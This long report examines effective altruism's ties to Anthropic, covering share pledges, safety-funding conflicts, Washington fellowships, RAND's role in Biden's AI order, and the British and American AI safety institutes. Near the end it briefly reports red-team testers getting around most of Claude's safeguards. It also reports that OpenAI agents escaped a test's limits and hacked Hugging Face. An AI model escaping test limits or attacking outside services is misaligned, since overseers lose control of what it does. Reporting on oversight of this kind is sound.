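In March, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer estimated that the seven pledges were worth $37.8 billion. According to Lichtenberg, each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and another holding of 846.8 million shares is about 5 per cent of the company. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4 per cent, worth $21 billion at the offering's valuation of $1.5 trillion. Eighty per cent of that is $17 billion, so the seven pledges are now worth almost $120 billion, about three times the March estimate. If the founders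 gave this away evenly over twenty years, they would give about $6 billion a year, roughly three times what the whole network of effective giving organisations directed in 2025.

Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still keep a say in the controlling vote. A founder who fears what a rival owner might do with the company therefore has one less reason to delay giving.

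Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund owns the other large holding, 846.8 million shares that were worth about $75 billion at the offering's valuation. Kahn reports that the fund will give money to charities and may support people whom AI has harmed directly, such as workers who lost their jobs to it. Employees have pledged shares too, and the company matches their donations, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount*. Nobody has published a total for staff pledges.

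Giving What We Can cannot enforce its pledge in court, and Torres told Transformer that "value drift", the gradual loss of one's earlier ideals, has already happened to leading effective altruists. David Callahan, editor of the magazine Inside Philanthropy, said that many very rich people give little in the early years, partly because they are busy, but he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of the movement, also expects them to follow through, and said the staff seemed "very smart and morally motivated".

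### Where the money may go

Most of the likely recipients have little to do with Anthropic. Staff who rely on GiveWell's recommendations will pay for malaria nets, vaccines and vitamin supplements. Woo writes in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that animal charities also expect to benefit, because effective altruists are interested in causes that other donors overlook. Some employees will give to political candidates, as they and the company have already done.

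Other money will go through advisers. Coefficient Giving runs funds for separate causes, including AI safety, and invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation offer similar services. These organisations know the field, which a newly rich engineer working long hours has little time to learn. But if most new donors follow the same few advisers, the number of independent judgments about what to fund will hardly increase.

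In October 2025, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Transformer points out that Anthropic's employees could do this only if they don't leave their funding decisions to Coefficient Giving. They would also have blind spots of their own, since many share its worldview.

### Safety groups that depend on Anthropic's shares

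A safety group might find that a new Anthropic model is more dangerous than the company has admitted. If investors believed the finding, Anthropic's share price could fall, reducing the value of the shares that the group's donors have promised to give away. A one per cent fall would cut the value of the founders' pledges by about $1.2 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving plans to spend on AI in 2026. Most findings would have no such effect, and some donors would be glad to learn the truth. Still, everyone in the group would know that its income was tied to Anthropic's success.

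Donors' funding choices may matter more than this sort of fear. Anthropic can use evaluations, alignment research and moderate proposals for regulation, and its employees tend to believe in them. Transformer expects groups that do such work to receive a lot of money, and those that want AI development stopped, such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to receive little. Even without censorship, the groups that the company finds reasonable would grow, and the others would become a smaller part of the debate.

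Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A funder could also turn her down because it thinks her campaign is unlikely to succeed, and outsiders can't tell the two reasons apart from the rejection alone. Coefficient Giving could answer the accusation most convincingly by making more grants to competent groups that oppose Anthropic.

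Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky himself has noted that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for the groups best placed to do the reviewing. A group that sells donated shares immediately would presumably satisfy the rule, but it might still hope for another gift the next year.

The groups have very different rules about accepting money from AI companies and their staff. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. This policy might still allow a gift from an ordinary Anthropic engineer, but METR says it has been stricter in practice and has turned donations down. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR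 AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from the companies' staff when Transformer checked in March.

Rules about direct gifts also miss money that arrives through a fund. If an Anthropic employee gives to Coefficient Giving, which then supports a safety group, the group has no direct relationship with the employee. This protects the group, because the employee cannot easily punish it for a particular report, but it does not help if the whole fund shrinks when Anthropic's share price falls.

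Wenar would be "very enthusiastic" about employees who used their money to improve their own industry, because they know it better than they know distant poverty. People worried about conflicts of interest recommend nearly the opposite. Anthropic's staff probably know which safety research is worth funding, but they should not choose their own inspectors. It would make sense for them to fund technical research directly and let donors with no shares in the company pay for audits.

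### Is effective altruism too close to the companies to restrain them?

Some of the harshest critics in the autumn of 2026 came from within AI safety. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published on the day of the public offering, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead.

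There is strong evidence of close ties between Anthropic and effective altruism. The movement's donors bought early shares, one of its leading grant-makers writes the company's safety policy, and many of its charities now hope for gifts from the staff. People in AI safety can still oppose Anthropic, however. On the day before the offering, the Center for AI Safety launched the MisAnthropic Statement, about the severe risks of the company's work. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates. Open Philanthropy had been one of the centre's large early funders, so that funding evidently did not stop the centre from criticising Anthropic. But the new money from Anthropic's staff has hardly begun to arrive, and Williams may be right about groups that come to depend on it.

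The centre's director, Hendrycks (2026), raises a more philosophical objection in *Suicidal Compassion*. He warns that utilitarians at AI companies want a universe full of happy AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. On the total view, the people now alive matter very little compared with the digital minds in Bostrom's estimate. If those minds would flourish without us, human extinction could seem acceptable.

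The same arithmetic can also make a utilitarian extremely cautious. Someone who expects an uncontrolled AI to fill the universe with nothing of value stands to lose all of those lives by building it carelessly. Hendrycks's worry therefore applies mainly to people who think AI successors would have good lives even if humans lost control of them. Nobody has surveyed Anthropic's staff about whether they believe this. The company employs someone to study the welfare of its models, but a person can worry that an AI might suffer and still think human extinction would be the worst possible outcome.

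In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and posts as So8res, judges the company by its leaders' own beliefs. The leaders say they can't stop the race to superintelligence but can at least run it more safely than their rivals. Soares is not sure whether that is wrong, but he argues that it brings an even greater duty to change the situation, and that Anthropic is not fulfilling it. His examples include a September television interview in which Dario Amodei changed the subject when Anderson Cooper asked whether he really believed AI could kill all humans.

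Amodei has publicly called for the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning that companies should coordinate to slow AI progress. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will not slow down alone. The two positions are consistent if a pause by one company would only help its rivals, but they require very little of Anthropic until the others agree. The best evidence that the company is sincere about coordination would be a sustained and expensive effort to bring about such an agreement, and people will disagree about whether essays and lobbying are enough.

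Defenders of the movement reply that its warnings are sincere. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to eNCA, Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP at an effective altruism conference that without these pioneers nobody would take the issue seriously today. Alexander's evidence is good evidence against the theory that companies invented the danger to sell their products. It does not answer Williams, because a person can sincerely fear AI and still find it hard to oppose the company that pays them.

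Sincerity would not reassure Torres, who argues that effective altruism has always made excuses for this sort of compromise. MacAskill advised Bankman-Fried to "earn to give", which could mean working for what MacAskill called "immoral organizations" to donate more. Torres expects the offering to send billions of dollars to the movement and thinks this should worry us.

The parallel with FTX holds only in part. Bankman-Fried gave away stolen money, and some charities had to return it. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pandemics and has written about the coming donations, told Transformer that nobody could claw back gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares, even if the AI industry collapsed. But "earning to give" fits Anthropic's staff rather well. An employee who doubts that the company should be building its next model can justify her work by telling herself, perhaps correctly,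 that her shares will save thousands of children from malaria.

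## Fellows and think tanks in Washington

Open Philanthropy began funding AI expertise in Washington in 2019, two years before Anthropic was founded. It gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security, according to grant text reproduced by the funding database Granted AI. By the end of 2021 the total had reached $97 million, almost all of CSET's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

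Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and later run IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. He joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and left in 2022 to become president of RAND, a much older and larger think tank than CSET. His CSET colleague Ben Buchanan also went to the White House. Another, Remco Zwetsloot, founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places specialists in government offices. In late 2023 Politico published a series of reports on the money behind this network, and people have argued since about whether Open Philanthropy was buying influence over AI policy.

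### How a funded fellowship works

Zwetsloot got the idea for Horizon while recruiting for CSET. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalls that people who knew the technology well had no policy experience and were risky to hire, and that it was often easier to teach policy people the basics of AI. Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a programme for the technical people and spent almost $3 million on the 2022 class. It offered fellows six or twelve months in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. The early fellows it listed included a computational astrophysicist and a man who had handled relations with Congress for the American Psychological Association. Horizon, an independent non-profit, then took over the programme.

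Horizon chooses the fellows and gives them about ten weeks of part-time training in how Washington works. They then talk to possible hosts, and a placement goes ahead only if both sides want it. Horizon pays the fellow for one or two years. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates earned $70,000, far less than AI companies pay. Zwetsloot did not want to attract people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. The host supervises the fellow and directs the work, according to a Horizon Institute for Public Service recruitment notice.

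Politico's first report, on 13 October 2023, found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen fellows working on AI in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises their placements. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main lieutenants on AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees involved in AI rules.

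A dozen people is very few in a government that size, but they worked in some of the offices where AI legislation was most likely to start. Both Open Philanthropy and Horizon published lists of fellows, so Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert is too strong. However, outsiders could not see which memos a fellow had written or whether a senator had taken the advice.

Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows by early 2026 and was preparing another 35, its largest class, according to a Horizon Institute for Public Service job notice. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others have gone to the White House, the Defense and Commerce departments, RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation. These hosts would be an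 odd choice for a programme meant to spread the views of a mostly left-leaning movement.

Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, shows $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million, or 39 per cent. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for donors they usually don't name, so Moskovitz and Tuna's share could be larger. Horizon also has donors with no obvious link to effective altruism, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

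Horizon reports that after their fellowships, all its alumni have gone on to full-time policy or public service jobs or to graduate study. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, makes the stronger claim that all of them stayed in policy and public service roles. Neither claim shows how many would have ended up in government without the fellowship.

### Which ethics rules apply

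The rules for fellows depend on where they work. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, universities and non-profits can lend staff to federal agencies. Staff on loan are subject to the criminal law on conflicts of interest much as civil servants are, so they may not act on matters that affect their own finances or those of the institution that lent them. The act's definition of a federal agency leaves out the offices of members of Congress and congressional committees, although Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner both write that the act covers fellows in Congress. Fellows in those offices come under House and Senate ethics rules instead. Senate offices, for example, have to report anyone who works for them for more than four weeks while being paid by an outside source.

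These rules are poorly suited to the conflict that concerns Horizon's critics. A Horizon fellow's employer is a non-profit that sells no AI products. If one of its donors owns shares in Anthropic, the fellow probably has no legal conflict of interest, even when advising on a bill that would affect Anthropic.

The act can also work without a donor's money, as it did in Buchanan's case. Matheny used it to bring Buchanan into the White House from CSET, where Open Philanthropy had funded his job. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month, according to records the Washington Examiner obtained.

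### Fellows paid for by companies and scientific societies

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) sent its first seven fellows to Capitol Hill in 1973. It now places more than 250 a year across the federal government, according to the STPF alumni network's *Who We Are*. That is about seven times Horizon's largest class.

Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, Google and other technology companies were supporting AAAS and indirectly paying for fellows who worked on AI in Congress, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. This is a more direct conflict of interest than Horizon's, since Microsoft and Google sell products that Congress might regulate. It also got much less attention, perhaps because AAAS does not promote a theory about the future of humanity. AAAS kept recruiting, and Vanderbilt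 University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) advertises a special group of AI fellows in the legislative branch for 2026–27.

TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, is closer to Horizon in size. By the end of 2025 it had placed 130 fellows. Thirty had become full-time congressional staff and five more were about to, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Its 15 fellows for 2026 advise on subjects including AI, data privacy, energy and export controls, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. A congressional office can therefore find a technologist to work on chip exports without going to Horizon.

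Philanthropists from the industry have also paid for more senior people. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) gives the example of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google with heavy investments in AI. His charity, Schmidt Futures, indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff while Aidinoff worked at the White House science office, where he later became chief of staff.

Companies can also reach congressional staff without paying their salaries. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that an industry non-profit flew a dozen aides to Austin in 2026 to meet executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung, which were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws. Companies also lobby directly. According to Lazzaro, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying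 in 2022. At Horizon's 2023 rates, 35 fellows would cost at most $3.7 million a year in salaries. That is far less, but fellows work every day in offices where lobbyists have to ask for a meeting.

### RAND under Jason Matheny

RAND has advised the American government since the 1940s, and government agencies still pay for most of its work. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million on unusual terms, "to be spent at RAND President Jason Matheny's discretion". Open Philanthropy said it was impressed by Matheny's work at IARPA, CSET and the White House. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million on the same terms that October, the month Biden issued his executive order on AI.

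The gifts continued after Politico reported on them. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* record later ones, and Open Philanthropy announced a further $6 million for one of RAND's research centres.

| Date | Sum | What Matheny used it for |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
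| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | The Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a research fund |

These five gifts come to $27 million, and Open Philanthropy gave another $14 million for biosecurity, making at least $41 million in all. That is a small part of RAND's income of several hundred million dollars a year, but most of that income comes from clients who want particular questions answered, while the gifts let Matheny choose the questions. Open Philanthropy had funded his previous think tank, so it could be fairly confident that he would choose questions it cared about.

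Open Philanthropy also funded many of the people around Matheny. It paid for Horizon, which placed fellows at RAND and once had Matheny on its advisory board. A congressional aide who asked RAND, CSET and a Horizon fellow for their opinions might therefore have heard only from people with the same funder.

Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, told VentureBeat that neither effective altruism nor its accelerationist opposite was "particularly helpful" for AI policy. He said that RAND prized diversity of thought and was not set up to let anyone push an ideological agenda.

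*The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) describes three other groups that arrived in 2023. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an offshoot of Rethink Priorities, got its money from that organisation, which Open Philanthropy funds. Eric Gastfriend, who founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Daniel Colson, who founded the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, had both organised effective altruist student groups. Gastfriend said he was paying for his group himself, while Colson had anonymous donors from technology and finance. Colson had begun to distance himself from the movement after FTX collapsed. Neither founder's group is evidence of Open Philanthropy's reach, though Matsakis places Colson's institute and the Rethink Priorities offshoot in the same ideological tradition.

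### The executive order of October 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4, on safety and security, required companies that developed "dual-use foundation models" (very capable general-purpose models that could threaten security) to tell the government about their training plans and safety test results. They also had to report who held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and how they protected the weights from theft. The same section required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on AI safety.

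Matheny was the first to connect RAND with the order, telling an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an important executive action due from the White House the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. In December Politico reported a larger role, saying that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist, and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4. Alstott had served with Matheny in the Biden White House, and Politico called both men well-known effective altruists, according to VentureBeat. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

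Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, collected these accounts in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He added that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023.

The six-out-of-six match shows that RAND and the White House agreed, but it is weak evidence of who convinced whom. Alstott testified less than six weeks before Biden signed the order, and an order that long would have been well advanced by then. He may have persuaded the White House, or he may have publicly recommended what he already knew was in the draft or had written himself.

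The statements from RAND are better evidence, although its president had reason to exaggerate his staff's importance when speaking to them, and its spokesperson had reason to play it down when answering Politico. Both accepted that RAND had contributed. Cruz asked for a detailed account of RAND's role. The drafts would show how much of the final wording was RAND's, but as far as is publicly known, nobody has released them.

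The origin of the provision on model weights is clearer. Critics noticed that RAND had published a report on protecting model weights at about the time the order required companies to explain how they protected theirs. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the report, told VentureBeat that his centre had no direct part in the order and did not know about it in advance. He also pointed out that AI companies had included securing model weights in their voluntary commitments to the White House months earlier. The companies are therefore at least as likely a source of this rule as RAND. Nevo's denial covers only his own centre, which was among RAND's smallest, and does not address what Alstott did.

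Nevo found Politico's tone conspiratorial. He said RAND had provided research to policymakers for decades and "it is literally what we do". He is right that drafting help from a think tank is ordinary. But the government is usually the client, and in 2023 RAND also had $16 million from a donor with firm views about AI, which a reader of the order could not have known.

Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, rejected the idea that effective altruists had duped anyone. He told VentureBeat that officials had worked on AI risks long before the movement reached Washington. Beall now sells AI testing and training to government, so he had some commercial interest in the subject, though he said his company took no philanthropic money.

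Cruz's letter is a useful collection of references, but it describes the network poorly. He wrote in September 2024 that Matheny was an Anthropic trustee, but Matheny's term had ended the previous December. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", though its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Most importantly, he treated section 4 as a plan to control speech, although the duty to report on training, tests and security had little to do with speech.

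Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty to report after less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports regular but had not finalized it. In April 2024, researchers at RAND had warned in a paper, which Cruz quotes, that the order "could be overturned by a new president", and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Congress passed no replacement. Some of the work that the order had started at the standards institute continued under other instructions, and a few states later wrote their own reporting duties.

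RAND probably helped to change federal policy, judging by what its own president said. The change lasted only until the end of the administration that had asked for the advice.

### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it extended the limits to chips just below the original cut-off. Effective altruists generally supported these controls. Buchanan worked on them in the White House, and Semafor, as quoted in the Washington Examiner, called him "one of the key architects". Matheny said RAND's analyses had informed the extension.

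Horizon's fellows also worked on export controls. One supported the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another, a data scientist at the bureau that administers them, studied whether they could reduce risks from AI and biology combined. Both fellows received offers to stay in government.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office when he and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. The Senate added it to its annual defence bill, but the final version left it out. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

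Chip controls are a poor test of the movement's influence because many other people wanted them. Someone who fears an uncontrolled AI may want fewer chips in a country with weak safeguards, but so may someone who fears the Chinese army and has never heard of longtermism. Banks is a national security hawk and would have had good reasons to write his bill even without a fellow. There are also commercial motives for the controls, since slowing Chinese laboratories helps American ones, including Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested.

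The movement is more likely to have affected how the controls worked than whether they existed. A limit on chips has to specify performance in technical terms, and the administration had to revise its rule within a year because Nvidia could design new chips that fell just below the limit. A hawkish senator can demand a tough rule without knowing where to set the limit. Few people do know, and Open Philanthropy had spent several years funding efforts to increase their number.

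In early 2025, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the controls on chip sales. The administration later rescinded the broad "diffusion" rule, as the Washington Examiner reported. Biden had issued that rule in his last week, and it would have limited chip sales to most of the world. The older restrictions on China remained, although Trump has changed them. The controls, which hawks supported, therefore partly survived the change of president, while the reporting duty in the executive order, which had fewer supporters in Trump's party, did not.

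### Is a funded fellow a conflict of interest?

Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write new laws. "That is a conflict of interest," he said. In 2024, Cruz similarly argued that AI staff whom agencies borrow from think tanks might shape policy to benefit the think tanks' funders.

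Stretton is wrong about who pays, since Open Philanthropy is a foundation and no AI company appears among Horizon's main recorded funders. His complaint still has some force because Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit from it personally, but the charity still gains when Anthropic does.

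Horizon answers that it takes no policy positions, that its donors span the political spectrum and that hosts alone direct the fellows' work. Zwetsloot says Horizon refuses money from anyone who appears to want a specific policy outcome, and that former employees of AI companies can be among the companies' sharper critics. Some fellows' work is unrelated to AI. One helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks.

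These answers deal well with the suspicion that donors send instructions. They are weaker on selection, because most applicants may already share the donors' concerns. Horizon says it does not screen for ideology, and a person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that the fellows disagree about both export controls and effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. In 2026 Horizon was also recruiting through ordinary university careers pages, which should widen the pool. A survey comparing the opinions of fellows and unsuccessful applicants would be better evidence than any of this, but there doesn't seem to be one.

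Critics in Politico's first report feared that the fellows would divert Congress from rules to restrain technology companies in the present. The placements it described don't fit this fear well, because Blumenthal's licensing plan would have restrained the companies considerably. Licences might also have protected the largest companies, but that is a separate question.

When it made the grants, Open Philanthropy said that AI and biotechnology could profoundly shape society and that policymakers needed better information about them. It was open about considering the subject important, and listed the RAND gifts on technology under "potential risks from advanced AI". The Washington Examiner, which is critical of the network, concedes that Buchanan's and Matheny's ties do not show that anyone dictated their opinions. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered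 only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

The simplest remedy would be for the government to hire its own experts. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that fellowships are not a long-term solution and that the government needs this knowledge permanently in-house.

### Under the second Trump administration

Most of the people who had written Biden's AI policy left government when the president changed. Many went to universities and think tanks, and some to AI companies, according to Pirate Wires. The institutions that had supplied or advised them fared much better.

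Matheny still ran RAND in April 2026, when it announced three new trustees, including experts in national security technology and nuclear security (RAND, 2026). A month earlier, RAND had named Matan Chorev, a foreign policy specialist, to lead its division on emerging risks, including those from AI (*Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President*, 2026). In ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, an interview from RAND's 75th anniversary year, Matheny said that political pressure was no worse than in earlier periods, partly because most of RAND's questions come from civil servants who stay when administrations change.

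Horizon prepared its largest class for 2026 and then advertised for the next one. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) invited students to apply by 30 August for placements of up to two years in federal agencies, Congress or think tanks. Within a month the Trump administration, which runs those agencies, was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", as Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

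## Government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States

In 2023 Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test the most capable AI models, and began to hire the in-house experts that Zwetsloot thought governments needed. Very few people had done such tests, and many of them came from AI companies or from groups that Open Philanthropy funded. Both governments recruited some of these people.

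### How extinction risk reached Downing Street

British ministers said little in public about human extinction before the spring of 2023. In April they committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Part of its job was to help Britain build and use such models.

On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Six days later the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. All three company heads signed it, along with hundreds of scientists and other executives. Policymakers were "in a state of panic"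 by the time Sunak announced in June that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

The government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce only after this change of mind, so he can't have caused it from inside government. He might have contributed from outside, since he had published a widely read essay, "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", in the Financial Times in April. But the May meeting is better evidence of whom Sunak was listening to, and the guests all ran AI companies.

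Effective altruist money played a smaller part in this. Open Philanthropy's early grants helped fund the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, but they could not have made hundreds of scientists agree with it.

### Hogarth's recruits

Hogarth had founded the concert website Songkick and the venture capital firm Plural, and had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* compares the new body to the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic, which could make decisions quickly without the usual layers of approval.

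Hogarth immediately asked AI specialists and safety researchers to get in touch, saying he had "£100m to spend on AI safety". Someone with no connection to him reposted the call on the EA Forum as *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, adding that Hogarth "seems to take X-risks from AI seriously". In May the government had still been talking about using the taskforce to improve public services. The shift towards safety is the first decision that Hogarth probably influenced, although the prime minister was about to host a safety summit and had his own reasons for it.

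By September the taskforce's advisory board included Paul Christiano and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had both warned publicly about catastrophe. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser also sat on it. The taskforce hired the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, a testing group that Christiano's research centre had set up, as partners. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI and had earlier helped start the governance team at the Future of Humanity Institute.

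### What Hogarth had to sell

Hogarth owned shares in companies that the taskforce might test or hire. Officials decided that four of them fell within its work. He sold his shares in Anthropic, the safety company Conjecture and the AI security company Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from the fourth, the image-generation company Stability AI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI firm, though the department had not considered it a conflict.

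The department set the sale price of Hogarth's Anthropic shares at their value in June 2023, when he took the post, so that he could not profit from later events. Anthropic was then worth a few billion dollars, a tiny fraction of its value at the 2026 public offering. Hogarth gave up a very large gain, and it would be unfair to say that he favoured Anthropic because he owned part of it.

The arrangement set looser limits on his other work. He continued to work at Plural but stayed out of its decisions on companies within the taskforce's scope, and he promised not to share confidential information with outside interests. A share sale is easy to verify, but it is much harder to tell whether something he learned in a government meeting affects his advice to his business partners.

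None of these rules covered his opinions. Ministers presumably knew them, since he had published them in a national newspaper two months earlier.

### The Bletchley summit

Sunak held the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park. Matt Clifford, one of his two representatives for the event, had co-founded a firm that invests in start-ups. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky science, and was vice-chair of Hogarth's taskforce.

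Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that, in the weeks before the summit, Sunak pressed other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged AI's potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not mention extinction and imposed no binding duties.

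GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) lists the UN secretary-general and the American vice-president among the summit's guests, but calls Sunak's interview with Elon Musk the biggest celebrity draw. The summit also had more lasting results. Governments asked Bengio to lead an international scientific report on AI risks, and several companies agreed to let governments test their models. Britain turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced one of its own.

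### What the institutes can do

The institutes usually test a model shortly before a company releases it. The company gives them access, and testers ask the model for help with tasks such as planning a cyberattack or making a pathogen. They also try to get around its safeguards and check how much it can do without human help. They then report to the company, which decides whether to change the model and when to release it.

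The British AI Security Institute, as it is now called, also publishes findings, briefs ministers and pays for research. The table compares the two institutes, using figures from the British government and the EA Crux Project, an unofficial online wiki.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Home when founded | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
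| First funding | £100 million, originally for the taskforce | $10 million |
| Name since 2025 | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Founded with power to demand a test or stop a release? | No | No |

In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute*. Testers got around most of the Claude safeguards they tested. They published this result in November, about a month after Anthropic began selling the model.

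British ministers have repeatedly declined to give their institute more power. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, the government replied that existing regulators should handle most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The government gave much the same answer that October to a question in the House of Lords about binding regulatory functions.

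The government became less sure of this in 2026. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters in August that he would consider making tests compulsory if necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He also called Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique" and said only the United States had anything similar.

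A few weeks later Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, which could not compel it to do so. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future. Anthropic has the closest ties of any large AI company to the effective altruism movement, from which the institute drew some of its first staff, but those ties evidently did not guarantee cooperation.

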